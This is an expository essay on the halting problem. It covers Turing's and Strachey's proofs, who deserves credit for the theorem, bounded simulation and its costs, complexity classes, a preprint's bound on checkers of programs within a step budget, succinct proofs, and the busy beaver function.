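# The halting problem and what bounded simulation can and cannot verify about programs

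## What is the halting problem, and why can no program solve it?

The halting problem is the problem of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop when run on that input or will run forever. Some cases are easy. A program whose only instruction is to print a word stops at once, and a program whose only instruction is to go back to its own beginning never stops. But a solution would have to be a single program that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and returns the correct yes or no after a finite time. No such program can exist. This result goes back, with some qualifications, to the British mathematician Alan Turing's work of 1936, and it remains the standard example of a well-defined question that computers cannot answer in general.

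The bounded halting problem asks whether a program, run on a given input, stops within T steps. Anyone can solve it by running the program for T steps and checking whether it has stopped. Without the bound, simulation may never give an answer, because a program still running after T steps may stop at the next step, a million steps later, or never. This difference matters to people who have to vouch for software they cannot watch forever, and it has recently entered the debate over whether anyone could guarantee that an AI system is safe. Whether a cleverer program could do better than simulation depends on what a program is, so we first need an exact definition.

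### A machine with two rules

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of squares, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned over one square at a time. It is always in one of finitely many states. For a given state and symbol under the head, a finite table of rules lists the symbol to write, the direction to move the head by one square, and the next state. The table is a partial function δ from Q × Σ to Σ × {L, R} × Q, where Q is the set of states, Σ is the set of symbols, and L and R stand for left and right. If the table has no entry for the current state and symbol, the machine halts. This convention comes from the logician Emil Post, not from Turing.

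A small example makes this concrete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, which Liesbeth De Mol revised in 2025, describes a machine with two states and four rules that fills a blank tape with 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Two of the four rules never come into play on a blank tape. Striking them out leaves these:

- in state A, with 0 under the head, write 0, move right and go to state B;
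- in state B, with 0 under the head, write 1, move right and go to state A.

A blank square counts as 0, and there is no rule for a 1. The table below shows the machine running on two tapes. Each entry shows the tape from the starting square onwards, with the letter of the current state just to the left of the symbol under the head.

| Steps taken | Blank tape | Tape with a 1 in the fourth square |
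|---|---|---|
| 0 | A0 0 0 0 0 … | A0 0 0 1 0 … |
| 1 | 0 B0 0 0 0 … | 0 B0 0 1 0 … |
| 2 | 0 1 A0 0 0 … | 0 1 A0 1 0 … |
| 3 | 0 1 0 B0 0 … | 0 1 0 B1 0 … (no rule: halts) |
| 4 | 0 1 0 1 A0 … | |

Each entry is a configuration, which consists of the machine's state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head. Together, these determine the machine's next step. A run is a sequence of configurations, each following from the one before. With the same two rules, the machine halts after three steps on one tape and never halts on the other, which is why the halting problem concerns a program together with an input.

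We know that the machine never halts on the blank tape because the head only ever moves right, onto unvisited squares that all hold 0, and both states have a rule for 0. Adding rows to the table would not prove this, however many we added. Watching for a repeated configuration would not help either, since the written part of the tape keeps growing and no configuration ever recurs. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, observe that endlessly repeating loops are the easy part of the subject, because a simulator can recognise a repeated configuration. The hard cases are runs that neither stop nor repeat. A short argument was enough for this machine, and the question is whether some program could find such an argument, or something equally good, in every case.

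### Programs as data

To judge another program, a program needs to take it as input. Turing made this possible by writing a machine's rules as a string of letters. State number i becomes a D followed by i copies of A, symbol number j becomes a D followed by j copies of C, the moves keep their letters, and a semicolon ends each rule. Replacing each character with a digit (1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D, 5 for R, 7 for the semicolon) turns the whole table into a single number, from which the table can be recovered. If the symbols 0 and 1 are numbered 0 and 1, the machine above becomes the string DADDRDAA;DAADDCRDA; and then the number 3133531173113325317.

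Turing then constructed a universal machine, which can simulate any other machine. Its tape holds the coded rules of the machine being simulated in one region and that machine's successive configurations in another. In each cycle, the universal machine reads the state and the scanned symbol from the latest configuration, finds the matching rule, marks what that rule prescribes, and copies out the next configuration with the changes made. Programmers would call this an interpreter. Turing built it almost entirely from routines for finding, comparing, copying and erasing symbols, and it treats both the rules and the configurations as text.

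The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently, is the claim that neither real computers nor mathematicians working by hand can compute anything that Turing machines cannot. A common version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, where "effective" means roughly that the method consists of finitely many exact instructions that someone could follow without ingenuity. The thesis is not a theorem, because "effective" is an informal notion, and Turing admitted that every argument for it must in the end appeal to intuition. His main argument is still a good one. A person who calculates can tell only finitely many symbols apart, can take in only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance, and has only finitely many relevantly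 different states of mind. If the work is split into its smallest operations, a machine with a table of instructions can perform each of them. Turing also sketched a proof that his definition of computability agrees with Church's, which looks quite different, and the definitions that others have proposed since then agree with it too. According to Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, the thesis is important because it justifies the step from "no Turing machine computes this" to an absolute limit on anything that computes.

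A machine with an endless tape and endless time is an idealisation, but it has more memory and time than a laptop or any other physical computer. A proof that this machine cannot do something therefore also applies to every computer we could build.

A yes-or-no question about programs, numbers or anything else that can be coded as text is decidable if some program stops with the right answer for every instance. It is semi-decidable if some program confirms every yes instance in finite time but may run forever on a no instance. The halting problem is at least semi-decidable, because the universal machine can run program p on input x and report "yes" if the run stops. If the run never stops, no report arrives, and the person waiting never learns that none is coming.

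### The proof

Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that some program H decides the halting problem. Given the code p of any program and any input x, H always stops and outputs "halts" if p halts on x and "runs forever" if it does not. H may use any method, such as simulating p, searching for proofs, or consulting a library of known theorems.

Now use H as a subroutine in a new program G, which takes the code of a program as its input:

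```
G(p):
    if H(p, p) = "halts", loop for ever
    otherwise, stop
```

So G applies H to the case of p running on its own code, then does the opposite of what H predicts. To do this, G copies an input, calls a subroutine, branches on the result and loops, all of which a Turing machine can do. A program can also take its own code as input. For example, a program that counts the words in a file can count the words in its own source file.

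Since G is a program, it has a code g. Suppose we run G on g. By assumption, H(g, g) has one of two values.

If H(g, g) is "halts", then G enters its endless loop and does not halt on g. If H(g, g) is "runs for ever", then G halts on g. Either way, H gives the wrong answer for (g, g), which contradicts the assumption that H answers correctly for every pair. Since that was the only assumption, no such H exists, and the halting problem is undecidable.

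Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after the method Georg Cantor used to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. A table can illustrate it, with a row for each program and a column for each program's code. Each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's code, so the diagonal cells record how each program behaves on its own code. G does the opposite of every diagonal cell, halting on a program's code exactly when that program does not halt on its own code. G's row therefore differs from the row of every program p, at least in the column for p. This is a contradiction, because G is a program and the table contains every program.

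Because the halting problem is undecidable, we can use reductions to prove that other problems are undecidable too. A reduction from one question to another is a computable translation that turns each instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. For example, the halting problem reduces to the question of whether a program halts when it starts on a blank tape. Given any program p and input x, we can mechanically construct a new program that first writes x on the blank tape and then behaves like p. The new program halts from a blank tape exactly when p halts on x. A program that decided the blank-tape question would therefore also decide the halting problem, which is impossible. Similar reductions show that many other questions about what programs do are undecidable.

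### A counterexample for every checker

Although the proof by contradiction shows that H cannot exist, the construction of G also applies to checkers that do exist. A checker here is any program that judges other programs, and many real ones try to predict halting. Take one that always gives an answer. The construction never used the correctness of H, so the same steps produce a real program on which this checker gives the wrong answer.

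Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, put the theorem in this form and had a computer check the proof. As far as they knew, this was the first time a machine had verified that some problem has no mechanical solution. They used programs in a simple version of LISP instead of Turing machines. Their interpreter takes a program, its data, and a number that limits how deeply function calls may nest, and it returns a special failure value if the run exceeds that limit. They defined a program as halting if some limit is large enough for it. Because their logic did not let them merely assert that a counterexample exists, they had to define a function that takes the text of any supposed checker and returns a program that the checker gets wrong. They also had to give a number for the limit. If the checker, running within the limit N, returns the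 answer that the constructed program does not halt, then that program halts within the limit N + 1. If the checker returns the answer that it halts, then no limit is large enough.

Boyer and Moore's first attempt at the construction had a flaw that informal versions hide. Their contrary program used two routines, CIRC and LOOP, whose definitions they added to the text of the checker. If the checker already had a routine called CIRC, the addition would either change how the checker behaves or have no effect, and the argument would fail. They fixed this by building the two names out of the checker's own text, so that the names could not already occur in it. Five of the ten lemmas they gave the theorem-prover serve only to establish that the addition does no harm. The whole proof took 75 minutes of computing time, and it shows that the argument does not rest on a trick of wording.

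Designers of real checkers seldom claim that their tools answer every question, though. A checker is called sound if every verdict it gives is right, even if it sometimes outputs "don't know" or runs for ever without a verdict. Suppose we build G from a sound checker in the same way, but also make G loop for ever if the output is "don't know". The checker then cannot give a verdict on the pair (g, g), because "halts" would make G loop and "runs for ever" would make G stop, so either verdict would be false. G therefore never stops on g, since either the checker outputs "don't know" and G loops, or the checker runs for ever and G never gets past that step.

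So anyone who knows that the checker is sound can see that G runs forever on g, but the checker cannot return that answer. Adding the missing case by hand produces a new sound checker, which has its own G for which it gives no answer. This process never ends, although each checker can be more useful than the last.

It also follows that no program can confirm every case of running forever. If one could, its steps could be alternated with those of a plain simulation, which confirms every case of halting. One of the two would eventually give an answer, so the halting problem would be decidable. Halting is therefore semi-decidable, because a finite run can prove that a program halts, but running forever is not, because no corresponding kind of evidence covers every program that fails to halt.

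### Common misreadings

Every program either halts on a given input or does not, and the theorem does not imply that any program's behavior is unknowable in principle. For any single instance, one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the right answer. We may not know which, but decidability requires only that a correct program exist. Any finite collection of instances is also decidable, by a program that contains a long enough list of answers. The theorem rules out a single method that is right about all of the infinitely many instances. The program G is built so that one particular checker fails on it, and a different checker may decide it correctly.

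Letting a program flip coins does not make the halting problem solvable either. Turing remarked in a footnote that, in the case he had in mind, an ordinary machine can replace one whose moves sometimes depend on arbitrary outside choices, by working through every possible sequence of choices in turn. The same idea applies to coin flips. If a coin-flipping checker gave the right verdict with a probability above one half for every program and input, an ordinary program could go through all sequences of flips, shortest first, and add up the probabilities of those that end in "halts" and of those that end in "runs for ever". Eventually the total for the right verdict, and only that total, would pass one half. The ordinary program could then give the right verdict with certainty, which the theorem forbids.

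Faster hardware does not help, because the proof does not depend on speed. A processor a thousand times as fast goes through the same configurations in a thousandth of the time, but a program that runs forever still never halts. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the argument works for practically any notion of computation, including machines with several tapes and machines with registers instead of a tape. Fixed finite memory is the one physical limitation that changes this result, because a machine with finitely many configurations must eventually halt or repeat one, though the number of configurations is usually far too large for this to be of practical use.

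Eric Hehner, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, raises a subtler doubt in *the Halting Problem*. He argues that the contradiction arises only when the checker is written in the same language as the programs it judges, so a checker in another language might escape it. But it would escape only if those programs had no way of running it. If their language is as powerful as a Turing machine, one can write an interpreter in it for the checker's language, and G can use that interpreter to run the checker and do the opposite of its verdict. By the Church–Turing thesis, there is no stronger kind of language that would put the checker out of reach. Hehner's point does hold when the programs are written in a deliberately weak language. A checker in a stronger language may well be right about every one of them, but it then no longer judges all programs.

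### Who proved it

Turing's 1936 paper does not contain the theorem, although textbooks usually credit it as the source. The word "halt" does not occur in the paper, and Turing's machines have no way to stop with a result. He was interested in real numbers whose digits a machine can write down. Since a number such as π has infinitely many digits, a well-behaved machine in his sense prints 0s and 1s forever. He called such a machine circle-free. He called a machine circular if it prints only finitely many digits, either because it stops or because it keeps running without printing more.

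Turing's central theorem is that no machine can tell circle-free machines from circular ones. If one could, it could be used to build a machine M that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, testing whether each is the code of a circle-free machine. When M finds the R-th such code, it computes the first R digits of that machine's output and writes down the R-th. Each step finishes, so M is circle-free. But M eventually reaches its own code. To write its next digit, it must then compute its own output up to and including that digit, which it can never do, so M is also circular, a contradiction. Turing knew of a shorter proof that reverses the digits on the diagonal, but feared it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

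Turing then asked whether a machine could determine if a given machine ever prints a given symbol, say 0. If one could, we could change the first 0 that a program prints, then the first two, and so on, and test each altered program to find out whether the original prints 0 infinitely often. The same method would work for 1, and the two results together would show whether the machine is circle-free. So the printing problem is undecidable as well. Turing used this to settle the question in his paper's title, the German mathematician David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. He showed that no general method determines whether a statement of first-order logic is provable. Church had reached the same conclusion independently.

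The printing and halting problems easily reduce to each other. A question about printing becomes one about halting if we alter the program to stop only when it is about to print the symbol. A question about halting becomes one about printing if we make the program print a special symbol just before it halts. A single finite run is enough to show that a program halts, but a circle-free machine must, for every number n, eventually print n digits. Lucas (2021) proves in *The origins of the halting problem* that this requirement makes circle-freeness strictly harder to decide than halting, so even a device that answered every halting question would not be enough to decide it. Hamkins and Nenu note that Turing's central theorem is therefore the weaker result, since it is less of an achievement to show that a harder problem has no solution.

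The halting problem in its present form came later. In a 1952 textbook, the logician Stephen Kleene stated that no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary machine, started in an arbitrary situation, eventually stops, and he gave a self-referential argument for it. Martin Davis named the problem. Hamkins and Nenu place the name's first appearance in Davis's 1958 book, but Lucas found it in lecture notes that Hartley Rogers issued in 1957 with Davis's manuscript at hand, and Davis thought he had probably used it in lectures as early as 1952. Programmers knew the result as folklore. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) gave a proof of a few lines in a letter to *The Computer Journal* headed "An impossible program". His routine P applies the supposed checker to P itself, loops if the answer is that P terminates, and returns otherwise. Strachey added that Turing had explained a proof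 to him in a railway carriage in 1953, but that he had promptly forgotten the details. According to the blogger egdaylight, several readers, including H. G. ApSimon, disputed Strachey's proof in the journal's next volume.

Lucas argues that Turing does not deserve credit for the theorem, because halting and printing are different properties. Some machines print and never halt, others halt without printing, and there are even machines for which the printing question is trivial and the halting question undecidable. He also takes Strachey's remark that he had never seen a proof in print as a sign that neither Strachey nor Turing thought the 1936 paper contained one. That seems to read too much into the remark, which may show only that Strachey did not know the paper well. Hamkins and Nenu agree with Lucas about what the paper contains, though Hamkins had himself credited Turing with the theorem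 in a 2021 book. But they consider it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" it, because the step from printing to halting needs no new idea and mathematicians often assign credit on such terms. The Cayley–Hamilton theorem, for example, is named after two men who proved only special cases. In their view, it is something of a historical accident that the subject came to focus on halting, since the printing problem would have served equally well.

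## What does running a program for a fixed number of steps settle, and at what cost?

A universal machine solves the bounded halting problem, which is to decide whether program p halts on input x within T steps. It simulates p on x one step at a time until p halts or T steps have passed, so it always returns the correct answer. The same simulation settles any other question about the first T steps, such as whether the program prints a 1 during them.

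We can write the halting problem in terms of these bounded questions. Let B(p, x, T) mean "p stops on x within T steps". Then p halts on x exactly when B(p, x, T) is true for some T. Each bounded question is decidable, so we can try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and if p halts on x, we will eventually find such a T. That T is a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a procedure which always stops can check, in this case by running p on x for T steps. To establish that p never halts on x, we would need B(p, x, T) to be false for every T, and no search can finish checking infinitely many values. Halting is only semi-decidable, even though each bounded question is decidable.

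A program that halts within one step budget also halts within every larger one, but a program that has not halted within its budget may still halt later. Take the two-rule machine from the previous section, which moves right over 0s and halts when it reaches a 1. Suppose the tape's only 1 is in square 1,000,001, counting the starting square as the first. The machine then halts after exactly 1,000,000 steps. For the first 999,999 steps, its states, symbols and moves are the same as on a blank tape, where it never halts, so watching those steps cannot distinguish the two runs. Inspecting the tape would reveal the 1 in this case, but other programs compute their stopping point as they run, so there is no such marker to find in advance.

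### Testing every program at once

Suppose we want to list all the programs that halt on a blank tape. We can order all programs by their code numbers. If we run program 1 to its end, then program 2, and so on, we never get past the first program that doesn't halt. If we instead run the first step of every program before the second step of any, we never finish the first round, because there are infinitely many programs.

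Dovetailing is a way to list all the programs that halt, even though some programs run forever. In round k, we run each of the programs 1 to k for one more step, so program 1 runs alone in round 1 and program 2 joins it in round 2. Every round is finite, and no program has to wait for another to stop. Program i takes its s-th step in round i + s − 1, so if it halts after s steps, we add it to the list in that round. By then, we have simulated at most (i + s − 1)(i + s)/2 steps. For instance, if program 3 halts after 5 steps, we add it in round 7, after at most 28 simulated steps.

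Every halting program eventually appears on the list, in the order in which the programs are found to halt. A program still missing after a billion rounds may appear in the next round or never. Dovetailing also works across the inputs of a single program. If a program halts on at least one input, we can confirm this by interleaving its runs on all inputs in the same way, even if it runs forever on most of them.

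### What a simulated step costs

So far we have counted the simulated program's steps, but the simulator takes more. For each step, it has to look up a rule in the program's text, which takes time that depends on the program but not on how long the run has lasted. The larger overhead comes from simulating the program's memory. A Turing machine may have several tapes, each with its own head. Extra tapes do not let it compute anything new, but they can make it much faster, and they bring it closer to a real computer. A universal machine has a fixed number of tapes but has to simulate machines with any number of them.

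*On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) showed that a one-tape machine can simulate a machine with several tapes if we accept a squared running time. The simulator interleaves the contents of all the tapes on its own tape, so that the symbols under the various heads sit side by side in one block. When the simulated heads move in different directions, the simulator has to sweep across everything written so far and shift some of the symbols by a block. The written part grows by at most a fixed number of squares per simulated step, so the sweep after step t takes at most a constant times t steps. Simulating T steps therefore takes at most a constant times the sum 1 + 2 + … + T, which is roughly T²/2.

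A year later, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, Hennie and Stearns used two tapes to reduce the simulation time to a constant times T log T. Their simulator keeps the symbols under the simulated heads in a home column and leaves most of the other symbols where they are. The storage areas on each side of the home column are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on columns wide, and each can hold two layers of symbols. To bring the next symbol into the home column, the simulator usually rearranges only the smallest areas, where the spare layer holds any overflow. It uses a larger area only when the smaller ones can no longer supply a symbol.

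The total stays low because the areas double in size. A rearrangement that reaches the i-th area takes a constant times 2^i steps, but is needed at most once every 2^(i−2) simulated steps. Over T simulated steps, the rearrangements of each size therefore take at most a constant times 2^i × T/2^(i−2), which equals 4T for every i. A run of T steps needs at most about log₂ T + 2 sizes, so the total grows no faster than T log T. Ignoring constants, the simulator takes about 20 million steps for a run of a million steps, instead of a trillion. The worst case for this method is a head that always moves in the same direction, as the head of our two-rule machine does.

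Hartmanis and Stearns also proved that packing two symbols into each square lets a machine do in one step what previously took two. Repeating this can remove any constant factor from the running time by using a larger set of symbols, so we can ignore constants and look only at how fast the running time grows.

### More time decides more questions

The time a simulation takes also determines how much extra running time guarantees that machines can do something new. Hartmanis and Stearns proved this result, the time hierarchy theorem, for machines that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Let t(n) and u(n) be two time limits for printing the n-th digit, both regular enough that a machine can mark off their values as it runs (n², 2^n and n! all qualify). If the ratio t(n)²/u(n) gets arbitrarily close to 0, then some machine prints, within the limit u, a sequence that no machine can print within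 the limit t.

Its proof adds time limits to the diagonal argument from the previous section. A machine D works through a list of all the machines that keep roughly to the limit t, starting by simulating the first. D must print its own n-th digit within u(n) steps, so it prints a 0 whenever the simulation has fallen behind. Simulating the machine up to its n-th digit takes D a constant times t(n)² steps, plus a setup delay. Eventually u(n) exceeds this total for some n. D has then computed the machine's n-th digit before its own is due, so it prints the opposite and goes on to the next machine on the list. D keeps to the limit u, but its sequence differs in at least one place from every sequence that a machine can print within the limit t.

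The square in the theorem comes from the one-tape simulation, and Hennie and Stearns replaced it with t(n) log t(n). Under the original theorem, a time limit must grow faster than n⁴ to guarantee that some machine within it can solve a problem that no machine limited to n² steps can solve. With the better simulation, a limit of n³ is enough.

Both papers extend the result to yes-or-no questions about strings of length n. So there are questions that a machine can answer within 2^(3n) steps but that no machine can answer within 2^n steps. No machine can answer them in polynomial time (within n^k steps for some fixed k) either. Bounded halting can be as hard as any of these questions, depending on how we write the step budget.

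### A long run in a short question

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, which here includes the step limit. A limit of one million steps takes 20 digits to write in binary but a million marks in unary, which uses one mark per step.

When the step budget T is written in binary, an input of length n can specify a budget of nearly 2^n steps, so simulation may take exponential time. No other method can avoid this in general, because every yes-or-no question that can be answered in exponential time reduces to bounded halting. If a machine M answers such a question within 2^q(n) steps on inputs of length n, where q is a polynomial, then M can be modified to halt when the answer is yes and loop forever when it is no. The modified machine halts on an input x within a budget slightly above 2^q(n) exactly when the answer for x is yes. Writing this budget in binary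 takes only about q(n) digits, so the original question can be translated into a bounded halting question in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for bounded halting would therefore provide one for every exponential-time question, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. Bounded halting is called complete for exponential time because it belongs to that class and every problem in the class reduces to it.

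When T is written in unary, the input is at least T symbols long, so simulation takes time polynomial in the input length n. The problem is then complete for polynomial time, meaning that every other polynomial-time problem can be translated into it using very little working memory. The memory limit is needed because a translation limited only to polynomial time could solve the original problem itself. Completeness suggests that extra processors would not help much. If many processors could cut the time for every such run to a power of log n, they could do the same for every polynomial-time problem, which most specialists doubt.

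Both versions involve the same programs, runs and simulation. "Exponential" here means only that answering a short question can require a very long run.

### Can a checker beat simulation?

Completeness rules out a checker whose running time is polynomial in the length of the program and of T in binary. It leaves open whether a checker that reads the code could be much faster than simulation, taking, say, √T steps. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a single-author preprint, answers much of this question. It is about a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether the program will perform a forbidden operation within T steps. The same argument works with halting in place of the forbidden operation.

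Let D be a checker that always returns a correct answer to whether a program halts within a given number of steps. For each budget T, we build a program d_T that contains T and can reproduce its own code, which lets it run D on the question of whether d_T halts within T steps. If D returns "yes", d_T loops forever, and if D returns "no", d_T stops at once. If D returned comfortably before step T, d_T would have time to do the opposite of the verdict within the budget, making the verdict wrong. Since D is always correct, it cannot return that early.

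The program is short, because T is the only part of it that changes. A budget of one billion adds just 30 binary digits. Pérez-Acle states the bound as

c · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀,

where t is the time D takes on d_T, ℓ is the length of its input (of order log T), and c and c₀ are constants, the first of which depends on D. The function g measures the overhead when d_T runs D. For an idealised random-access machine, which can reach any memory cell in one step, g is linear, and D must take at least a fixed fraction of T steps. Other machines have a weaker guarantee. If the overhead were t log t, the inequality would give only about T/log T steps, and if it were t², only about √T. The often-quoted slogan that a checker must spend the whole budget therefore holds up to a constant factor, on machines that can run one another's programs at nearly full speed.

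The idea is not new. Pérez-Acle presents the proof as an adaptation of the time hierarchy argument and adds an explicit short program on which a given checker must be slow. The paper is a preprint, but that matters less than usual because the proof is a paragraph long and uses standard steps.

He also ran the construction in his Simulation 1, which tested eight checkers, each on a program built to contradict it, at eight budgets T that doubled from 8 to 1,024 steps. Simulating one step of a program took a checker one step. The checker that simulated the program for the whole budget was right every time, using T + 1 steps, and was also right on all 40 cases of a separate benchmark of harmless programs. Each of the other seven was wrong about the program built to contradict it at every budget. Two of them simulated too little, stopping after T/2 or √T steps. One scanned the program's text for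 the forbidden instruction, and another judged the program by its length. The remaining three ignored the program; one approved everything, one rejected everything, and one chose at random.

With a budget of 1,024, the half-budget checker simulates 512 steps, finds nothing forbidden and returns "permitted" after 513. This answer is wrong because its adversary, which has been running a copy of the checker, performs the forbidden operation at step 515. Against the full-budget checker, the adversary's copy does not finish until the deadline has passed. The adversary then performs the forbidden operation a few steps later, but the bounded question does not cover those steps. The coin-flipping checker presumably lost all eight rounds because the experiment used fixed random seeds, which let the adversary's copy reproduce the same flips. With fresh flips, it would have been right some of the time.

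These results follow from the theorem, so the simulation illustrates the proof and does not add evidence for it. The bound applies to checkers that must be right about every program, so neither the theorem nor the simulation shows that fast checkers are usually wrong. A checker that may return "don't know" can be as fast as its designers like. Pérez-Acle draws a practical consequence for sandboxes, closed environments in which a program can run without doing harm. If a check before execution must be right in every case, then in the worst case it cannot be faster, by more than a constant factor, than running the program in a sandbox for T steps and blocking the forbidden operation if it comes up.

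### Real computers have finite memory

Halting is undecidable for machines with endless tape, but it is decidable for machines with a known, fixed amount of memory, and every real computer's memory is fixed. A computer with m bits in total, including the bits that record which instruction comes next, has at most 2^m configurations. If it runs for 2^m steps without stopping, it must have visited some configuration twice. Each configuration determines the next, so the program will repeat the same cycle forever. Running the program for 2^m steps is therefore enough to decide whether it halts.

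But the step limit is enormous. For m = 300, which is less than 38 bytes and too little to store a line of text, 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. A computer that took 10^18 steps per second would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds, or roughly 5 × 10^54 times the age of the universe.

A simulator can often stop much earlier by running two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other, and comparing their configurations as it goes. If the program is in a cycle, the two configurations eventually match, and a short cycle is detected soon. This method stores only two configurations instead of a record of all of them. It helps little with a loop that adds 1 to a 64-bit counter, because the loop repeats a configuration only after 2^64 passes, which take about 585 years at a billion passes per second. If a program takes input from outside the machine, such as from a network, a repeated configuration does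 not prove that it will never stop, because its configuration no longer determines its next step.

Most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time method can replace waiting for a repetition, but nobody has proved it. The problem is to decide whether a program halts on an input without using more than m squares of tape, with m in unary. A simulator can do this with little memory. It needs room for the m squares and for a counter that runs up to the number of possible configurations, and the counter's length is roughly proportional to m. The problem therefore belongs to PSPACE, the class of questions that a machine can answer with memory polynomial in the length of the input. It is also complete for that class, by a translation like the one for exponential time. Given a question that some machine answers within q(n) squares, we write down the machine (altered to loop when its answer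 is no), the input, and q(n) marks. A polynomial-time method for halting with bounded memory would therefore give one for every question in PSPACE.

| Question | Bound in | Complete for | Is there a polynomial-time method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does p halt within T steps? | binary | exponential time | No (proved) |
| Does p halt within T steps? | unary | polynomial time | Yes, simulation |
| Does p halt within m squares of tape? | unary | polynomial space | Probably not (unproved) |

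In a corollary, Pérez-Acle applies the budget theorem to finite machines. He sets T = 2^m and concludes that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some program of about m bits. But those m bits are the length of the program's code. The program may need far more than m bits of memory to run the checker, in which case it is not one of the m-bit machines that the objection is about. The corollary therefore does not prove that deciding halting for those machines takes 2^m steps. Such a proof would settle the open problem just mentioned by showing that PSPACE contains questions with no polynomial-time method.

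A checker that correctly decides whether any program using at most m bits of memory halts must itself use more than m − c bits, where c is a constant that depends on the length of the checker's code. If it used less, a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts would fit into m bits, and the checker would be wrong about it. So, apart from that constant, a laptop doesn't have enough memory to run a checker that is right about every program that fits on a laptop with the same amount of memory.

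### Checking a run without repeating it

Suppose someone else has run the program for T steps and wants to convince us of the outcome. They could send a record of every configuration, but reading it would take at least as long as the run. Cryptographers have developed a far shorter form of evidence, called a succinct proof of computation. A prover produces a short string, and a verifier checks it in time that grows only with the length of the input and some power of log T.

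In one common design, the prover first writes out the run as a table with a row for each configuration. Every row has to follow from the previous one by the program's rules, so a false claim about the outcome requires at least one faulty row. A verifier that checked a few random rows would probably miss it. The prover must therefore encode the table using polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a single fault in the table causes errors at a large share of the points in the encoded version. The prover then computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the encoded table, which makes it infeasible to change entries later. Finally, the verifier picks random positions, and the prover reveals the entries there with evidence that they match the fingerprint. A false claim has a limited chance of surviving each check and a negligible chance of surviving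 enough of them. A variant known as a SNARK derives the random positions from the fingerprint itself, so the prover can send everything in a single message.

Succinct proofs are consistent with the budget theorem, which applies to a checker that receives only the program and the budget. The verifier also receives a proof, which the prover made by running all T steps and then doing further work on the encoding. Many verifiers can then rely on that single run instead of repeating it themselves.

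We can try to repeat the diagonal trick against the verifier. Let e be a program that searches for a proof that "e does not halt within T steps" and halts as soon as it finds one the verifier accepts. If e found one within T steps and halted, the verifier would have accepted a proof of a false statement. The designers choose the size of the fingerprint so that finding such a proof should take far more than T steps. So e finds nothing in time and is still running after T steps. An outside prover who has watched all T steps can then prove that e did not halt within them.

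This kind of verification does not give certainty, because the verifier would accept some proofs of false statements. The method assumes that nobody can find such a proof with a feasible amount of work. Pérez-Acle points out that a separate question is whether bounded questions with T in binary have short certificates that a checker could verify quickly and without any risk of error. If both the yes and the no answers had them, every exponential-time question would belong to NP, the class of questions whose yes answers have certificates that a machine can check in polynomial time. Whether they all do is an open problem.

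## How long would one have to wait before concluding that a program never halts?

A program that is still running when a simulation reaches its step limit may still halt later. For every program size, there is a limit after which no program of that size halts. If we knew that limit, we could conclude that any program of that size still running after it would run forever. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó defined the smallest such limit, as a function of program size, to give a simple example of a function that no program can compute.

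Radó used Turing machines with two symbols, 0 and 1, and started them on a tape of 0s. The size of a machine is its number of states, n. Its table has 2n places for rules, one for each pair of state and symbol, and each place is either empty or holds one of 4n rules (two symbols to write, two directions to move, n next states). There are therefore (4n + 1)^(2n) machines with n states. Since this number is finite, there is a longest run among the machines that halt, and the busy beaver function S(n) is the number of steps in that run. By convention, the final step, in which the machine has no rule to follow, also counts, so a machine with no rules halts after one step.

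S(1) is 1. A one-state machine with a rule for 0 moves to the next square, finds another 0 there and applies the same rule forever, so the only one-state machines that halt do so immediately. For two states the answer is 6. One machine that runs this long has three rules:

- in state A, with 0 under the head, write 1, move right and go to state B;
- in state A, with 1 under the head, write 1, move left and go to state B;
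- in state B, with 0 under the head, write 1, move left and go to state A.

| Rules applied | Tape (state to the left of the scanned symbol) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 A0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 B0 |
| 2 | 0 0 A1 1 |
| 3 | 0 B0 1 1 |
| 4 | A0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 B1 1 1 (no rule: halts at step 6) |

Any two-state machine that has not halted after 6 steps on a blank tape never will, so running all 6,561 of them for 6 steps shows which ones halt. In general, S(n) is the smallest step limit at which simulation correctly answers the halting question for every n-state machine on a blank tape. With any smaller limit, we would wrongly conclude that the longest-running machine that halts never does.

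### No computable waiting time

Suppose some program could compute, for each n, a number f(n) at least as large as S(n). Given any n-state machine, we could compute f(n), simulate the machine on a blank tape for that many steps, and answer "runs forever" if it was still going. This would decide whether any machine halts on a blank tape, which the reduction in the first section showed is impossible. (Recoding a machine to use only two symbols does not change whether it halts.) So no computable function is an upper bound on S.

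A direct construction shows that S eventually exceeds every computable function. Given any computable function f, we can replace f(n) by the largest of f(1), …, f(n), so that f never decreases. For each k, we can build a machine that writes k marks, using one state per mark, then computes f(2k + 1) from them, and finally counts up to the result before halting. The computing and counting need a fixed number of states c, whatever k is, so the whole machine has k + c states, which is at most 2k once k is at least c. The machine runs for more than f(2k + 1) steps, so S(2k) is greater than f(2k + 1). Since neither function ever decreases, S is greater than f at both 2k and 2k + 1, and therefore at every size from 2c onwards.

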